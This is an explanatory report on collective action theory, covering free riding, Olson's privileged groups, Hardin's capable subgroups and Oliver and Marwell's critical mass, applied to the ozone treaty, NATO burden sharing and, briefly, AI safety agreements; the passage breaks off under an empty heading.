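# Privileged groups, critical mass and dominant players in collective action: theory, the ozone agreement and AI

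## Public goods, free riding and the ozone agreement in outline

Collective action is a group's joint effort to obtain something that will benefit all its members, including those who do nothing to help. Some groups fail at it even though they have as much to gain as groups that succeed, and social scientists disagree about why. One case they argue over is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty in which governments agreed to cut, and later to end, most uses of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. This layer, a region of the stratosphere rich in ozone, absorbs ultraviolet radiation that would otherwise damage crops and cause more skin cancer and cataracts. The best known of the chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam.

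One explanation for the ozone agreement's success is that few players were involved, and another is that one of them was dominant. David Hume made the case for small numbers in the 1730s, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the project fails if he drops out, but a thousand people cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. A dominant player is a state or firm whose stake, output or power is far larger than anyone else's, and in the ozone case it was the United States. The legal scholar Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argued that the country had so much to lose from ozone depletion that it would have gained by acting alone. The economist Birdal, in *Political Economy of Environmental Protection*, put more weight on its ability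 to punish countries that stayed out.

The two explanations are hard to distinguish using this case alone. According to figures that Sunstein cites, the United States accounted for almost half of the world's CFC use in the mid-1970s. When one country has half of the total, only a few others can have large shares, so a group with a dominant member also tends to have few members that matter. Which explanation is right also matters for newer problems, including whether one leading AI company or state could bring the others into an agreement on safety.

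### The ozone layer as a public good

A public good is one that nobody can stop others in the group from enjoying once it exists, even if they didn't pay for it. The ozone layer is a public good because a government that spends nothing on replacing CFCs still has ozone overhead, and no other government can take it away as a penalty. Birdal sorts public goods by how far their benefits reach: a lighthouse serves the ships near it, pest control serves a group of neighbouring countries, and the ozone layer serves everyone on Earth. States usually provide public goods at home by levying taxes or passing binding laws, but there is no world government to do this for global public goods.

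Free riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. With ozone, the free rider is a country that keeps using cheap CFCs while its neighbours pay for substitutes. Countries contribute here by refraining from something harmful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such situations constraint cases and distinguishes them from cases where people pool money or labour to make something new, but the temptation to free ride is the same in both.

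According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three conditions together produce the temptation to free ride. Each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, a member's own contribution probably costs that member more than it returns, and one member's choice has little effect on what the others do. A small country with a few refrigerator factories met all three conditions in the 1980s. The United States fit them much less clearly. A large part of any benefit it got from lower emissions would have come from its own cuts, and if Sunstein is right about its costs and benefits, the second condition did not hold for it either.

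Jointness of supply is the degree to which a good costs the same however many people enjoy it. The ozone layer is fully joint in this sense, since the world's population has grown from about five billion in 1987 to more than eight billion now, and shielding the additional people has not used up any ozone. Economists often include this property in the definition of a public good, as Birdal does when he requires that one person's consumption leave no less for others. This report treats it separately from non-excludability because a good can have either property without the other. Anyone can fish in the open sea, but each catch leaves fewer fish. A cable television company can cut off viewers who do not pay, though an extra viewer takes nothing from the others. Jointness matters for the argument about group size because, where it is complete, a country that protects the ozone layer for its own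 sake loses nothing when a hundred others benefit too.

### A game with two countries

A two-country game shows why a group can fail to provide a good that all its members want. Each country decides, without a binding agreement, whether to cut its emissions. In the version that Birdal takes from the economist Todd Sandler, a cut costs the country that makes it 6 and gives each country a benefit of 5. The table below compares this with a second version in which the cost is 3.

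| | Each cut costs 6 | Each cut costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cut | 4 each | 7 each |
| One cuts, the other does not | −1 for the one that cuts, 5 for the other | 2 for the one that cuts, 5 for the other |
| Neither cuts | 0 each | 0 each |

When cutting costs 6 and the other country cuts, a country that also cuts ends with 4 (two benefits of 5, less the cost of 6), while one that does not ends with 5. If the other country does not cut, cutting leaves a loss of 1 and not cutting leaves 0. Whatever the other does, a country is better off by 1 if it does not cut. Both reason this way and both get 0, although each would have had 4 if both had cut. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. Strictly speaking, neither country ends up free riding, because neither produces the good, but the incentive to free ride has stopped them from producing it.

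If the cost falls to 3, a country that cuts gets 7 instead of 5 when the other also cuts, and 2 instead of 0 when the other does not. Cutting is better by 2 in either case, so both countries cut without a treaty, threats or trust.

Only the cost of a contribution relative to the contributor's own share of the benefit has changed. If a cut costs less than 5, each country makes it on its own. If it costs more than 10, it costs more than it is worth to the two countries together, and they are right not to make it. The problem arises when the cost is between 5 and 10, and it grows with the size of the group. If a hundred countries each gain 5 from every cut, a cut that costs 6 brings total benefits of 500, but nobody makes it because the contributor still receives only 5.

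Real countries are unequal, which can break the deadlock. Suppose the cost is still 6, but one of the two countries gains 8 from each cut, perhaps because it has more people to protect. That country will cut regardless of what the other does, because each of its cuts leaves it 2 better off. The smaller country still gains only 5 from its own cut, so it does nothing and gains 5 from the larger country's cut at no cost to itself. The economist Mancur Olson built his theory of groups on this possibility.

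The game assumes, for simplicity, that each cut is worth the same however many others are made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives policing as a case where this does not hold. Someone may be tempted to avoid paying for a police service that millions of others support, yet join a neighbourhood patrol if there were no police at all. That person's best choice depends on how much others are already doing, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma.

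### Three ways in which efforts combine

The game also assumes that contributions add up. Addition is one of three common aggregation rules, which determine how much of the good individual efforts produce together.

Under the sum rule, only the total effort counts. Emission cuts are the standard example, because a tonne of CFCs that one country keeps out of the air is as good as a tonne from any other. This holds better for CFCs, which last long enough to spread around the globe, than for sulphur, which the wind carries to particular neighbours. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest effort sets the level for everybody. The usual example is an island whose residents each build a stretch of the sea wall, where the water comes in over the lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest effort counts. If one laboratory discovers a cure for a disease, everyone can use it, and the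 partial progress of other laboratories adds nothing.

The same costs and benefits produce different games under the three rules. The next table gives the result for one country when contributing costs 3. Under the sum rule, every contribution yields 5 to each country. Under the weakest-link rule, each country gets 5 only if both contribute, and under the best-shot rule, each gets 5 if at least one does.

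| Rule | Both contribute | It contributes alone | The other contributes alone | Neither contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Weakest link | 2 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Best shot | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Under the sum rule, a large contributor can achieve a good deal alone, but only in proportion to its size. A country with half the world's emissions can eliminate that half, but not the rest, and other countries can undo its cuts by emitting more. Sunstein likewise says of ozone that no nation could eliminate the problem on its own, even though acting alone was worth the cost for some nations.

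Under the weakest-link rule, a large contributor has no advantage if it builds only its own stretch of wall. The two countries in the table face a problem of trust, because contributing is worthwhile only if the probability that the other will contribute is above 60 per cent. At a cost of 4, the figure in Birdal's version, this threshold rises to 80 per cent. A rich or powerful member can change the others' situation by paying for their stretches or by penalising those who do not build. Any penalty above 3 would be enough here, since a country would then lose less from a wasted contribution than from the penalty.

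With a best-shot good, one capable member can provide everything without an agreement to bring in the others. The difficulty is that each country in the table would contribute if it expected the other not to, but would much prefer to wait and get 5 while the other contributes. Two equal countries may both wait, or both pay for the same discovery. If one is far better placed than the other, there is less doubt about who will act.

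Protecting the ozone layer depended mainly on the sum of countries' efforts, because the damage depends on the total chlorine and bromine that reaches the layer. It also had a best-shot element, because once a chemical company had found a workable substitute for a CFC, other countries did not need to find it again, though they might have to pay for it. A dominant player could therefore contribute by developing substitutes as well as by cutting emissions, so a country's share of emissions is an incomplete measure of what it could do.

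### The ozone agreement, 1974 to 2026

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the hypothesis that CFCs drift up intact to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. In March 1977 a conference of the UN Environment Programme adopted a World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer. The United States banned CFCs as propellants in most aerosol sprays in 1978. Negotiations on an international agreement began in 1981.

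The first treaty, the Vienna Convention, followed in March 1985. Its members agreed to cooperate on monitoring, research and data exchange, but did not commit to any reductions (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026*, 2026). Two months later, British Antarctic Survey scientists reported the ozone hole, a severe thinning of the ozone layer over Antarctica that returns each southern spring.

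Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it came into force in January 1989. It obliged developed countries to control some CFCs and halons, which are related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries received a grace period in which they could increase their use. At a meeting in London in 1990, the parties tightened the timetable and added ten more CFCs, along with the solvents carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. They also set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs of compliance for developing countries. The Protocol and its parent treaty, the Vienna Convention, now each have 198 parties, including every country. The parties have kept amending the Protocol, most recently in 2016 to cover hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes that do not damage the ozone layer but warm the climate.

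By November 2026 the parties had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaties. The chemicals already in the air take decades to clear. Their level in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has since fallen by about a third, measured against the level before the hole appeared. Those figures come from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency that co-sponsors a scientific assessment of the ozone layer every four years. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the 2022 assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 values under current policies by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The executive summary of the next assessment is already out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according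 to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a page of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, and at its worst the mass of missing ozone was 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. But the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. It averaged 9.6 million square miles (25 million square kilometres) at the height of the season, according to NOAA (2026), which attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research team, estimated that the hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had been at their 2000 levels.

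A gap in the treaty poses a more lasting threat to the timetable. The Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that manufacturers use up as raw material for other products, on the assumption that only 0.5 per cent of the amount produced would escape and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) reported in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that production has instead risen and that about 3.6 per cent typically leaks. They projected that if leaks continue at that rate, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes could recover about seven years late (range six to eleven).

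## Olson's view: groups act when one member's stake is large or the group is small

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily organise to pursue it, because each is tempted to free ride on the others. Until the 1960s most social scientists had assumed that groups pursue common interests much as individuals pursue private ones. Olson concluded that members of a large group will contribute only if they are compelled or individually rewarded. He thought small groups can do better, partly because one member may gain enough from the shared good to make providing it alone worthwhile. The main difficulty in his theory is whether that reason has anything to do with group size.

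### When one member will pay for everything

Let V be the value of the good to the whole group, F the fraction of that value that goes to one member, and C the total cost of providing the good. The member's own benefit is F times V, so this member gains by paying the entire cost if

FV > C

Olson calls a group privileged if at least one member meets this condition for some amount of the good.

Suppose ten property owners would save a total of 100 if their town cut its property tax, and they could win the cut by spending 15 on lobbying. Olson also uses property-tax lobbying as an illustration, but these figures are invented. If the ten own equal amounts of property, each saves 10. Nobody will spend 15 to save 10, so the tax stays as it is and the group misses a net gain of 85. If one of them instead owns 30 per cent of the property, that owner saves 30, spends 15 and comes out 15 ahead, while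 the other nine get their tax cut free. The group is now privileged, although its size and the total value of the tax cut haven't changed.

### Too little of the good, at one member's expense

If each further tax cut of the same size is harder to win than the last, the large owner will stop lobbying sooner than the group would like.

| Tax cut | Cost of winning it | Saving to the group | Saving to the owner with 30 per cent |
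|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 100 | 30 |
| Second | 25 | 100 | 30 |
| Third | 40 | 100 | 30 |
| Fourth | 70 | 100 | 30 |
| Fifth | 120 | 100 | 30 |

The large owner pays for two cuts and stops, because the third costs 40 and saves that owner only 30. The third and fourth cuts are also worth making for the ten owners together, who miss a further net gain of 90 without them.

In Olson's notation, where T is the amount of the good, a member stops where F × dV/dT = dC/dT, so that the member's share of any extra benefit equals the extra cost. The group would do best where dV/dT = dC/dT. Since F is less than 1, the member stops too soon. The gap narrows as F grows. An owner with half the property would pay for the third cut, and an owner with three quarters would also pay for the fourth. Olson therefore expected a group with unequal members to do better than one of the same size with equal members.

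Inequality also affects who pays. The large owner has paid the whole cost of 40 and received 30 per cent of the benefit. Suppose the second-largest owner has 20 per cent of the property. Without the large owner, this owner would have paid 15 for the first cut to save 20. But with two cuts already made, the next one costs 40, so the second-largest owner pays nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, by which he meant only a mismatch between sacrifices and benefits, without any moral judgement.

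A large member has little power to change this. It can threaten to stop contributing, but the others need not believe it, because it would lose more than anyone else. In practice, costs are usually shared less unevenly than in the example. A member that has paid heavily has less left for other things and becomes reluctant to buy more of the good, while members that got it free can afford to add something.

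### Defence spending in NATO

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, looked for this pattern in NATO. They treated deterrence as a public good for the allies and predicted that a larger ally would spend a larger share of its income on defence, as well as a larger sum. Suppose one ally has twice the population of another, with the same income per person and the same tastes, and spends exactly twice as much. An extra unit of defence costs both the same but is worth twice as much to the larger ally. Either the larger ally will want to buy more or the smaller one will want to buy less, so the proportional split cannot last.

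They ranked 14 allies by the size of their economies in 1964 and by the share spent on defence. The United States came first on both counts, spending 9.0 per cent, and Luxembourg last, spending 1.7 per cent. The rank correlation was 0.49 in 1964 and 0.635 in 1960, where 1 means the two orderings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Both correlations were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and differences in income per person did not explain the 1964 result. Among 97 members of the United Nations, larger economies also tended to pay more of their assessed contributions, with a correlation of 0.40.

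With only 14 allies, one or two countries can change the correlation a lot. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but the second-heaviest burden, 7.7 per cent, while it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. The 1964 correlation is 0.73 if Portugal is excluded, 0.36 and no longer significant if the United States is excluded, and 0.65 if both are excluded.

A comparison within NATO gives better evidence about the cause. For common facilities such as pipelines and supply depots, each ally paid a negotiated percentage of every addition. A country that pays a tenth of the cost of each extra unit and gets a tenth of the benefit has no reason to stop while the total benefit of another unit exceeds its total cost. Smaller allies tended to pay a larger share of their income for these facilities, with a correlation of −0.54 between size and share of income paid. The same countries thus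 shared two defence costs in opposite ways, much as Olson and Zeckhauser expected. But they pointed out that the facilities were in continental Europe and became the property of the host countries, which gave several smaller allies a private reason to pay.

Later researchers doubted that the main correlation was evidence of free riding. Plümper and Neumayer (2015), in *Free-riding in alliances*, objected that large countries have wider military interests, so they would spend more anyway. One test is to check whether large countries outside alliances also carry heavier burdens, but Oneal and Whatley (1996), in *The effect of alliance membership on national defense burdens, 1953–88*, noted that researchers had rarely done so. Lanoszka, in *Do Allies Really Free Ride*, argued that if European allies now seem to free ride, it is because of a Cold War bargain with the United States in which they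 agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. The correlation also weakened. Sandler and Shimizu, in *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, found almost no evidence that rich allies carried poor ones between 1999 and 2009, and the first sign of it in 2010.

Recent figures fit the prediction badly. NATO estimates for 2025, reported by Euronews (2026), put Poland's defence spending highest at 4.48 per cent of GDP, followed by Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia. The United States spent 3.22 per cent. In revised figures from ICDS (2026), an Estonian research centre, Poland and the three Baltic states were the only allies that spent 3.5 per cent or more. The United States still accounted for 59 per cent of all NATO spending, according to DW, but these four much smaller countries close to Russia spent a larger share of their GDP.

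Olson and Zeckhauser had allowed for something like this. Their model concerns how highly each ally values defence, and they noted that a country on an enemy's border may value it more than a distant one. On that reading, Poland has a large stake for its size. However, if we infer a country's stake from its spending, the theory can explain any pattern of spending, so testing it requires a separate measure of the stake. Poland's army also protects Poland first, so part of its spending buys a private good.

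### What small numbers can do

None of the ten equal owners will pay for a tax cut alone, but two of them could split the cost of the first one and each come out 2.50 ahead. Olson calls such a group intermediate because no member would provide any of the good alone, but the group is small enough that others would notice if one member didn't contribute. The group needs at least some coordination to get the good, and Olson considered the outcome indeterminate because each owner would still prefer to be one of the eight who pay nothing.

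A latent group is so large that no single contribution makes a noticeable difference. Nobody reacts when one member refuses to contribute, so Olson expected these groups to get nothing without selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person has contributed. His examples in *collective action* (2008), an entry in a dictionary of economics, include unions that make membership a condition of employment and medical associations that offer their members publications and insurance.

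Whether a contribution is noticed matters because it can affect whether others contribute. If one of ten contributors stops paying, costs rise noticeably for the other nine, and they may stop too. A member who foresees this may keep paying, since losing the good would be worse than paying a tenth of its cost. The political theorist Michael Taylor thought the idea of noticeable contributions had misled many writers. In *Introduction to ‘The Possibility of Cooperation’*, Taylor (1987) pointed out that a contribution can be noticeable and still benefit the contributor less than it costs. It becomes worthwhile if other people's contributions depend on it.

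Bargaining is also easier among a few members, and it can achieve more than a single large member would alone. Two owners who each hold half the property would stop at the third tax cut if they acted separately, because the fourth costs 70 and saves each of them 50. If they split the cost, each pays 35 to save 50, and they get the amount that is best for them jointly. Olson argued that two large firms in an industry have a reason to keep bargaining until they reach this point. In a larger group, somebody has to find and persuade more people, and those willing to pay will keep trying to spread the cost.

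Bargaining can be hard even in a small group. In his book, Olson contrasted lobbying with price-fixing, where a single firm that stays out of the cartel can expand its sales until the others gain nothing from the agreement. Nearly every firm must therefore join, so each can hold out for better terms. A lobbying group can usually manage without one of its members, so a member gains less by holding out.

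Olson analysed a single decision about how much to contribute, whereas countries and firms usually face the same decision again and again. Taylor studied these repeated choices, in which a member can contribute on condition that others did so last time, which he called conditional cooperation. In the two-country game described earlier, where a cut in emissions costs 6 and is worth 5 to each country, both get 4 a year as long as both keep cutting. A country that stops gets 5 in the first year and, if the other then stops for good, nothing afterwards. If each country values next year's payoff at 90 per cent of this year's, a permanent 4 a year is worth 40 today, compared with 5 for stopping. The threat of stopping for good can sustain cooperation as long as each country values next year's payoff at a fifth or more of this year's. It does not guarantee cooperation, because if each country expects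 the other not to cut, neither will.

The same threat is less convincing among a hundred countries. When one of two countries stops cutting, the other loses 1 a year by continuing, so its threat to stop is easy to believe. But if one of a hundred stops, the other ninety-nine still get 489 each by continuing, and would get nothing if they ended the agreement to punish the defector. To make the threat work, they would also need to know what all hundred were doing. Taylor thought that, of the effects of group size, the growing difficulty of conditional cooperation most deserved to be taken seriously.

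Olson's direct evidence for small groups was weaker. He cited the sociologist John James, who found that in a large banking firm, the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that did not averaged 14. Organisations choose the size of their committees, so this difference may reflect a habit of giving decisions to small committees rather than how well those committees perform. Olson also cited controlled experiments by A. Paul Hare, in which groups of five boys generally did better than groups of twelve. These experiments avoid the problem of organisations choosing group size, but they do not show what happens when one member has far more at stake than the rest.

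### Size and stake are separate claims

Olson tended to treat large stakes as a feature of small groups. In a very small group, he wrote, each member gets a substantial part of the gain simply because there are few others. This is true if the members divide a fixed total, as when a town refunds a total of 100 to its property owners however many there are, but not if the good has complete jointness of supply. If the town cuts its tax rate instead, and the number of equal owners rises from ten to twenty, each still saves 10, because each owner's share of the saving (F) halves while the total saving (V) doubles from 100 to 200.

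The table below shows whether anyone will pay alone when the good costs 15.

| Group | Gain to the largest member | Will it pay alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal members sharing 100 | 10 | No |
| Ten members sharing 100, one with 30 per cent | 30 | Yes |
| A thousand members sharing 100, one with 30 per cent | 30 | Yes |
| Five equal members sharing 100 | 20 | Yes |
| Five equal members who gain 10 each | 10 | No |

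Halving the group from ten to five helps it act only if each member then gains more. Adding 990 small members doesn't change whether the group acts if the largest member's gain stays at 30.

Olson considered complete jointness in a footnote. He imagined a small group with a good so cheap that any member would pay for it, and then supposed that millions of people joined the group without raising the good's cost. He conceded that someone would still provide the good, but dismissed the case as empirically trivial and the amount provided as tiny compared with what the millions would want. The ozone layer, which is fully joint in supply, is closer to this case than he might have expected.

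Taylor examined Olson's arguments about size separately. He accepted that larger groups usually cost more to organise, but found that a member's net benefit falls as the group grows only if members get in each other's way or if having more members raises the cost. He agreed with Russell Hardin, who gave the main role to a capable few, that the correlation between a group's size and its likelihood of being privileged is probably very weak.

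A change in costs can also change a group's type. Congleton (2015), in *The Logic of Collective Action and beyond*, argued that politics, technology and culture help determine how many groups are privileged. If a new technique reduced the cost of the first tax cut from 15 to 9, each of the ten equal owners would gain by paying for it alone. But each might still wait for another to pay. Taylor thought Olson's presumption that a privileged group will act was perhaps safe only when just one member is willing to pay. This is a reason to expect more from one dominant player than from several large ones.

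The two claims also imply different behavior. A member that acts because of its own stake doesn't need promises from others, and it contributes only as much as suits it. Members of a small group who cooperate conditionally act together, and each stops if the others do. The American ban on most CFC aerosols in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol, looks like the behavior of a country with a large stake. The Protocol looks more like a bargain, since governments promised cuts to one another.

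## Hardin, Oliver and Marwell's view: a capable few matter more than group size

A group can obtain a shared good even if no member would provide it alone, as long as a few members would gain by providing it together. The political theorist Russell Hardin made this point central to his book *Collective Action* (1982), and the sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell built a theory on it over the next decade. In their account, the number of people who want a good matters less than how much those with the most interest and resources can contribute, and whether those few can find one another.

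### Hardin's k

Hardin used the letter k for the smallest number of members who would gain by providing the good even if nobody else contributed. Wikisum's *Hardin*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, quotes its description of such a subgroup as one that "just barely stands to benefit from providing the good". The economist Thomas Schelling had used the same letter for much the same quantity in a 1973 article on choices between two options that affect other people, such as whether to wear a helmet in ice hockey. Schelling's k was the smallest number of people who would come out ahead if they all made the choice that each would rather avoid, while everyone else kept avoiding it.

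The table illustrates k with the example of the property owners who want a tax cut. It gives k for three possible costs of winning the cut, assuming that the owners who pay can split the cost so that each of them gains.

| Owners and their savings | k if the cut costs 15 | k if it costs 25 | k if it costs 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten owners who save 10 each | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Ten owners: one saves 30, one saves 20, eight save 6.25 each | 1 | 1 | 2 |
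| Twenty owners who save 10 each | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Twenty owners who save 5 each | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Making the ten owners' savings unequal lowers k, even if the total is still 100. Doubling the number of owners raises k only if the total stays at 100, so that each saves 5 instead of 10.

A group with k = 1 is privileged in Olson's sense. Hardin called every other group latent, whatever its size, which is a broader use of the word than Olson's. He thought Olson had conflated two ways of sorting groups, one by whether a member would provide the good alone and the other by the number of members. Small groups may often have a small k, but they don't have to.

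If k is above 1, the members who could provide the good still face a dilemma among themselves. Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985), in *A Theory of the Critical Mass. I*, imagine a neighbourhood of 1,000 homes whose local school is about to close. Closure would cut each home's value by $20,000, and the owners can prevent it by hiring a lawyer for $100,000. Five owners splitting the fee would only break even, so k is 6. Each of the six would pay about $16,700 to save $20,000.

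If only those six owned homes there, none of them could free ride, because the case would collapse if one dropped out. But there are 994 other owners, any of whom could take a place among the six, and each owner would rather be one of the 994. A value of 6 for k means that six owners could gain by acting, but it doesn't determine which six or whether they will act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the contributors may resent seeing so many people benefit without contributing.

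The six must also have the money. If no household can spare more than $2,000, fifty must contribute, although each would still come out $18,000 ahead. Unequal resources can therefore reduce the number of contributors, just as unequal stakes can. A developer with 50 unsold homes in the same neighbourhood would lose $1 million if the school closed, and so could pay the lawyer's whole bill and still come out $900,000 ahead. Hardin described a real case in which an industrialist was willing to give $27,000 in campaign contributions to obtain a tax change worth $15 million to him and $150 million to other people.

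Hardin also doubted that selective incentives could explain how groups begin. A union can make membership a condition of employment only once it exists, so somebody must have organised it without that incentive. His capable subgroup is one answer to who organises a group first, and other scholars later applied the idea to groups of powerful states.

### When a larger group does better

Olson expected larger groups to do worse at collective action. Oliver and Marwell argued in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988) that this is true only if the cost of the good rises with the number of people who use it. They began with studies in which size seemed to help. Spilerman had found in 1970 that a larger Black population made a riot more likely in American cities of the 1960s, and that nothing else seemed to matter. Scott and El-Assal had found that student body size was the only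 significant predictor of disturbances on college campuses.

Marwell had suggested in 1970 that a small but steady proportion of students will demonstrate over a given kind of event, and that a demonstration needs a minimum number of them. A large university would therefore be more likely to have enough willing students. The correlations fit that explanation, but they would fit others too, because large populations have more of almost everything, including grievances.

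Oliver and Marwell's example of a good that size does hurt is a university department whose members must share their computer terminals. If half the members want to work at any one time, a department of 10 needs 5 terminals and a department of 100 needs 50. A $500 terminal meets a fifth of the need in the small department and a fiftieth in the large one. A member would therefore buy one for the department only if full access were worth more than $2,500 to that member in the small department, or $25,000 in the large one. (Oliver and Marwell's own figures are twice as high, because they count one terminal as a tenth of the small department's need.)

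Oliver and Marwell had to invent the rule about sharing, which they thought significant because when extra users raise the cost in proportion, people can usually be kept out, and the good is then not a public good. Extra users make no difference to the person who pays if jointness of supply is complete. For example, Oliver and Marwell had to buy simulation software for their research, and they put it in a public file because other people's use of it cost them nothing.

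The relevant cost is the cost to the people who act. A tax break costs the treasury more if it covers a thousand firms instead of one, but lobbying for it may cost the same. Protecting the ozone layer is a mixed case, because the cost doesn't rise with the number of people under the layer but does rise with the number of countries that emit CFCs.

### The chance that someone will pay

If extra users do not raise the cost, a larger group is more likely to include somebody who will pay all of it. Oliver and Marwell's illustration is the fee for connecting a university computer centre to BITNET, an early academic network. Suppose that one user in a hundred has both enough interest and enough grant money to pay the fee alone. The probability that a given user will pay is then p = 0.01, and the probability that the user will not is q = 0.99. If users are independent of one another, the probability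 that none of n users will pay is qⁿ, so the probability that at least one will is

1 − qⁿ

| Users at the centre (n) | Expected number who would pay | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 100 | 1 | about 63% |
| 1,000 | 10 | nearly 100% |

Larger centres are more likely to include someone unusually rich or keen because they have more people, even if those people are on average no richer or keener than those at small centres. If nobody could afford the fee, p would be zero and no centre would be large enough.

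The formula also shows how quickly costs must rise before size becomes a handicap. If the fee rose with the number of users, so that a centre ten times as large had only a tenth of the proportion of people able to pay, the chance of a connection would stay at about 10 per cent for all three centres. It would fall with size only if the proportion shrank faster than that. Oliver and Marwell argue more generally that size helps if the group is unequal enough for the wider choice of contributors to outweigh the higher cost.

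### Fewer contributors in a larger group

Their second example concerns goods that several people must pay for together. The users of a computer centre want a $125 program, and on average each is willing to give $5. If everyone is willing to give exactly $5, buying the program takes 25 contributors, whether the centre has a hundred users or ten thousand.

Oliver and Marwell then vary the amounts around the same average of $5. They compare a normal distribution, in which amounts spread evenly on both sides of $5, with a skewed one, in which most people would give a little less than $5 and a few would give much more. To find the smallest number of contributors, they add up the amounts, starting with the most generous user, until the total reaches $125.

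| Users | All willing to give $5 | Normal distribution | Skewed distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 17 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 16 | 7 |

With 100 users and the normal distribution, 20 users contribute. One gives $8, six give $7, twelve give $6 and one adds the last $3. With 10,000 users and the skewed distribution, seven users contribute, giving $22, $21, $20, $19, $19, $18 and $6. Only about one user in ten thousand would give as much as $22, so a centre with a hundred users is unlikely to have such a user.

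Hardin had proved that a more unequal group needs fewer contributors. Oliver and Marwell added that an unequal group needs fewer contributors when it is larger, which is the paradox in their title. Organising seven people takes less work than organising twenty, so a group of 10,000 that needs seven contributors may find it easier to act than a group of 100 that needs twenty, even though the larger group has 9,993 free riders instead of 80.

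The example exaggerates the effect of skewness. Oliver and Marwell write that both distributions have a standard deviation of $1, but the probabilities they list for the skewed one imply about $2.25. A skewed distribution of the same type with a standard deviation of $1 gives 20, 16 and 14 contributors, close to the normal distribution's 20, 17 and 16. Most of the drop to 15, 9 and 7 therefore comes from the wider spread of contributions. The paradox still holds, because the number of contributors falls as the group grows, but the effect is small unless members differ a lot.

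The example also assumes that the largest givers will find one another and that each will give the full amount, regardless of how many others could have given it. Both assumptions need defending, and Oliver and Marwell discuss them in other papers.

### When early contributions discourage later ones

Whether people give depends partly on what their contribution would add to what others have already given. A production function relates the total contributed to the amount of the good produced. When it is a straight line, as in the two-country game, nobody's decision depends on anybody else's. Oliver and colleagues thought straight lines were rare in collective action and studied two kinds of curve.

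On a decelerating curve, each contribution adds less than the one before. Their example is a middle-class district where residents phone the city about a pothole. The first call gives a 40 per cent chance of a repair, and each later call adds less. The last two columns of the table use invented values to show what each call is worth to the person who makes it.

| Call | Chance of repair after the call | Worth to a resident who values the repair at $20 | Worth to a resident who values it at $50 |
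|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | $8 | $20 |
| Second | 70% | $6 | $15 |
| Third | 80% | $2 | $5 |
| Fourth | 85% | $1 | $2.50 |

Suppose a call takes $3 worth of time and everybody values the repair at $20. Two residents start the action by calling, without any agreement, and the rest free ride. Nobody makes a third call, so the chance of a repair stays at 70 per cent.

The order in which people contribute can change the total. Suppose only three residents know about the pothole, one who values the repair at $50 and two who value it at $20, and each calls at most once. If the $50 resident calls first, one of the others makes the second call, but a third call isn't worth making for the last resident. If the two $20 residents call first, the third call is still worth making for the $50 resident, and the chance of repair reaches 80 per cent.

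The most interested people usually contribute first, but this can reduce what the group gives. In simulations by Oliver and colleagues, going from the most to the least interested cut the total contribution by as much as 20 to 30 per cent compared with the opposite order. One remedy is for a large donor to offer to match what others give, which makes the others go first. On a decelerating curve, a dominant player that acts early can remove the others' reason to act, even if it wants them to follow.

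Sometimes far more people are willing to contribute than the good requires. In the neighbourhood with the threatened school, suppose that the first $10,000 spent on a lawyer gives a 90 per cent chance of success and the next $10,000 adds only 2 points. An owner gains from helping with the first $10,000 if the school is worth more than about $11,100 to them, and from helping with the next $10,000 only if it is worth more than $500,000. With the spread of interests that Oliver and colleagues assume, about 630 of the 1,000 owners would help with the first stage and none with the second. At $100 each, those 630 owners could supply $63,000, but the group needs only $10,000.

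The problem in such a case is deciding who pays, and each owner has a reason to understate their interest. Oliver and colleagues expected the most interested to pay in the end, partly because others expect them to. People may also take turns, as academics do in chairing their departments.

### When early contributions encourage later ones

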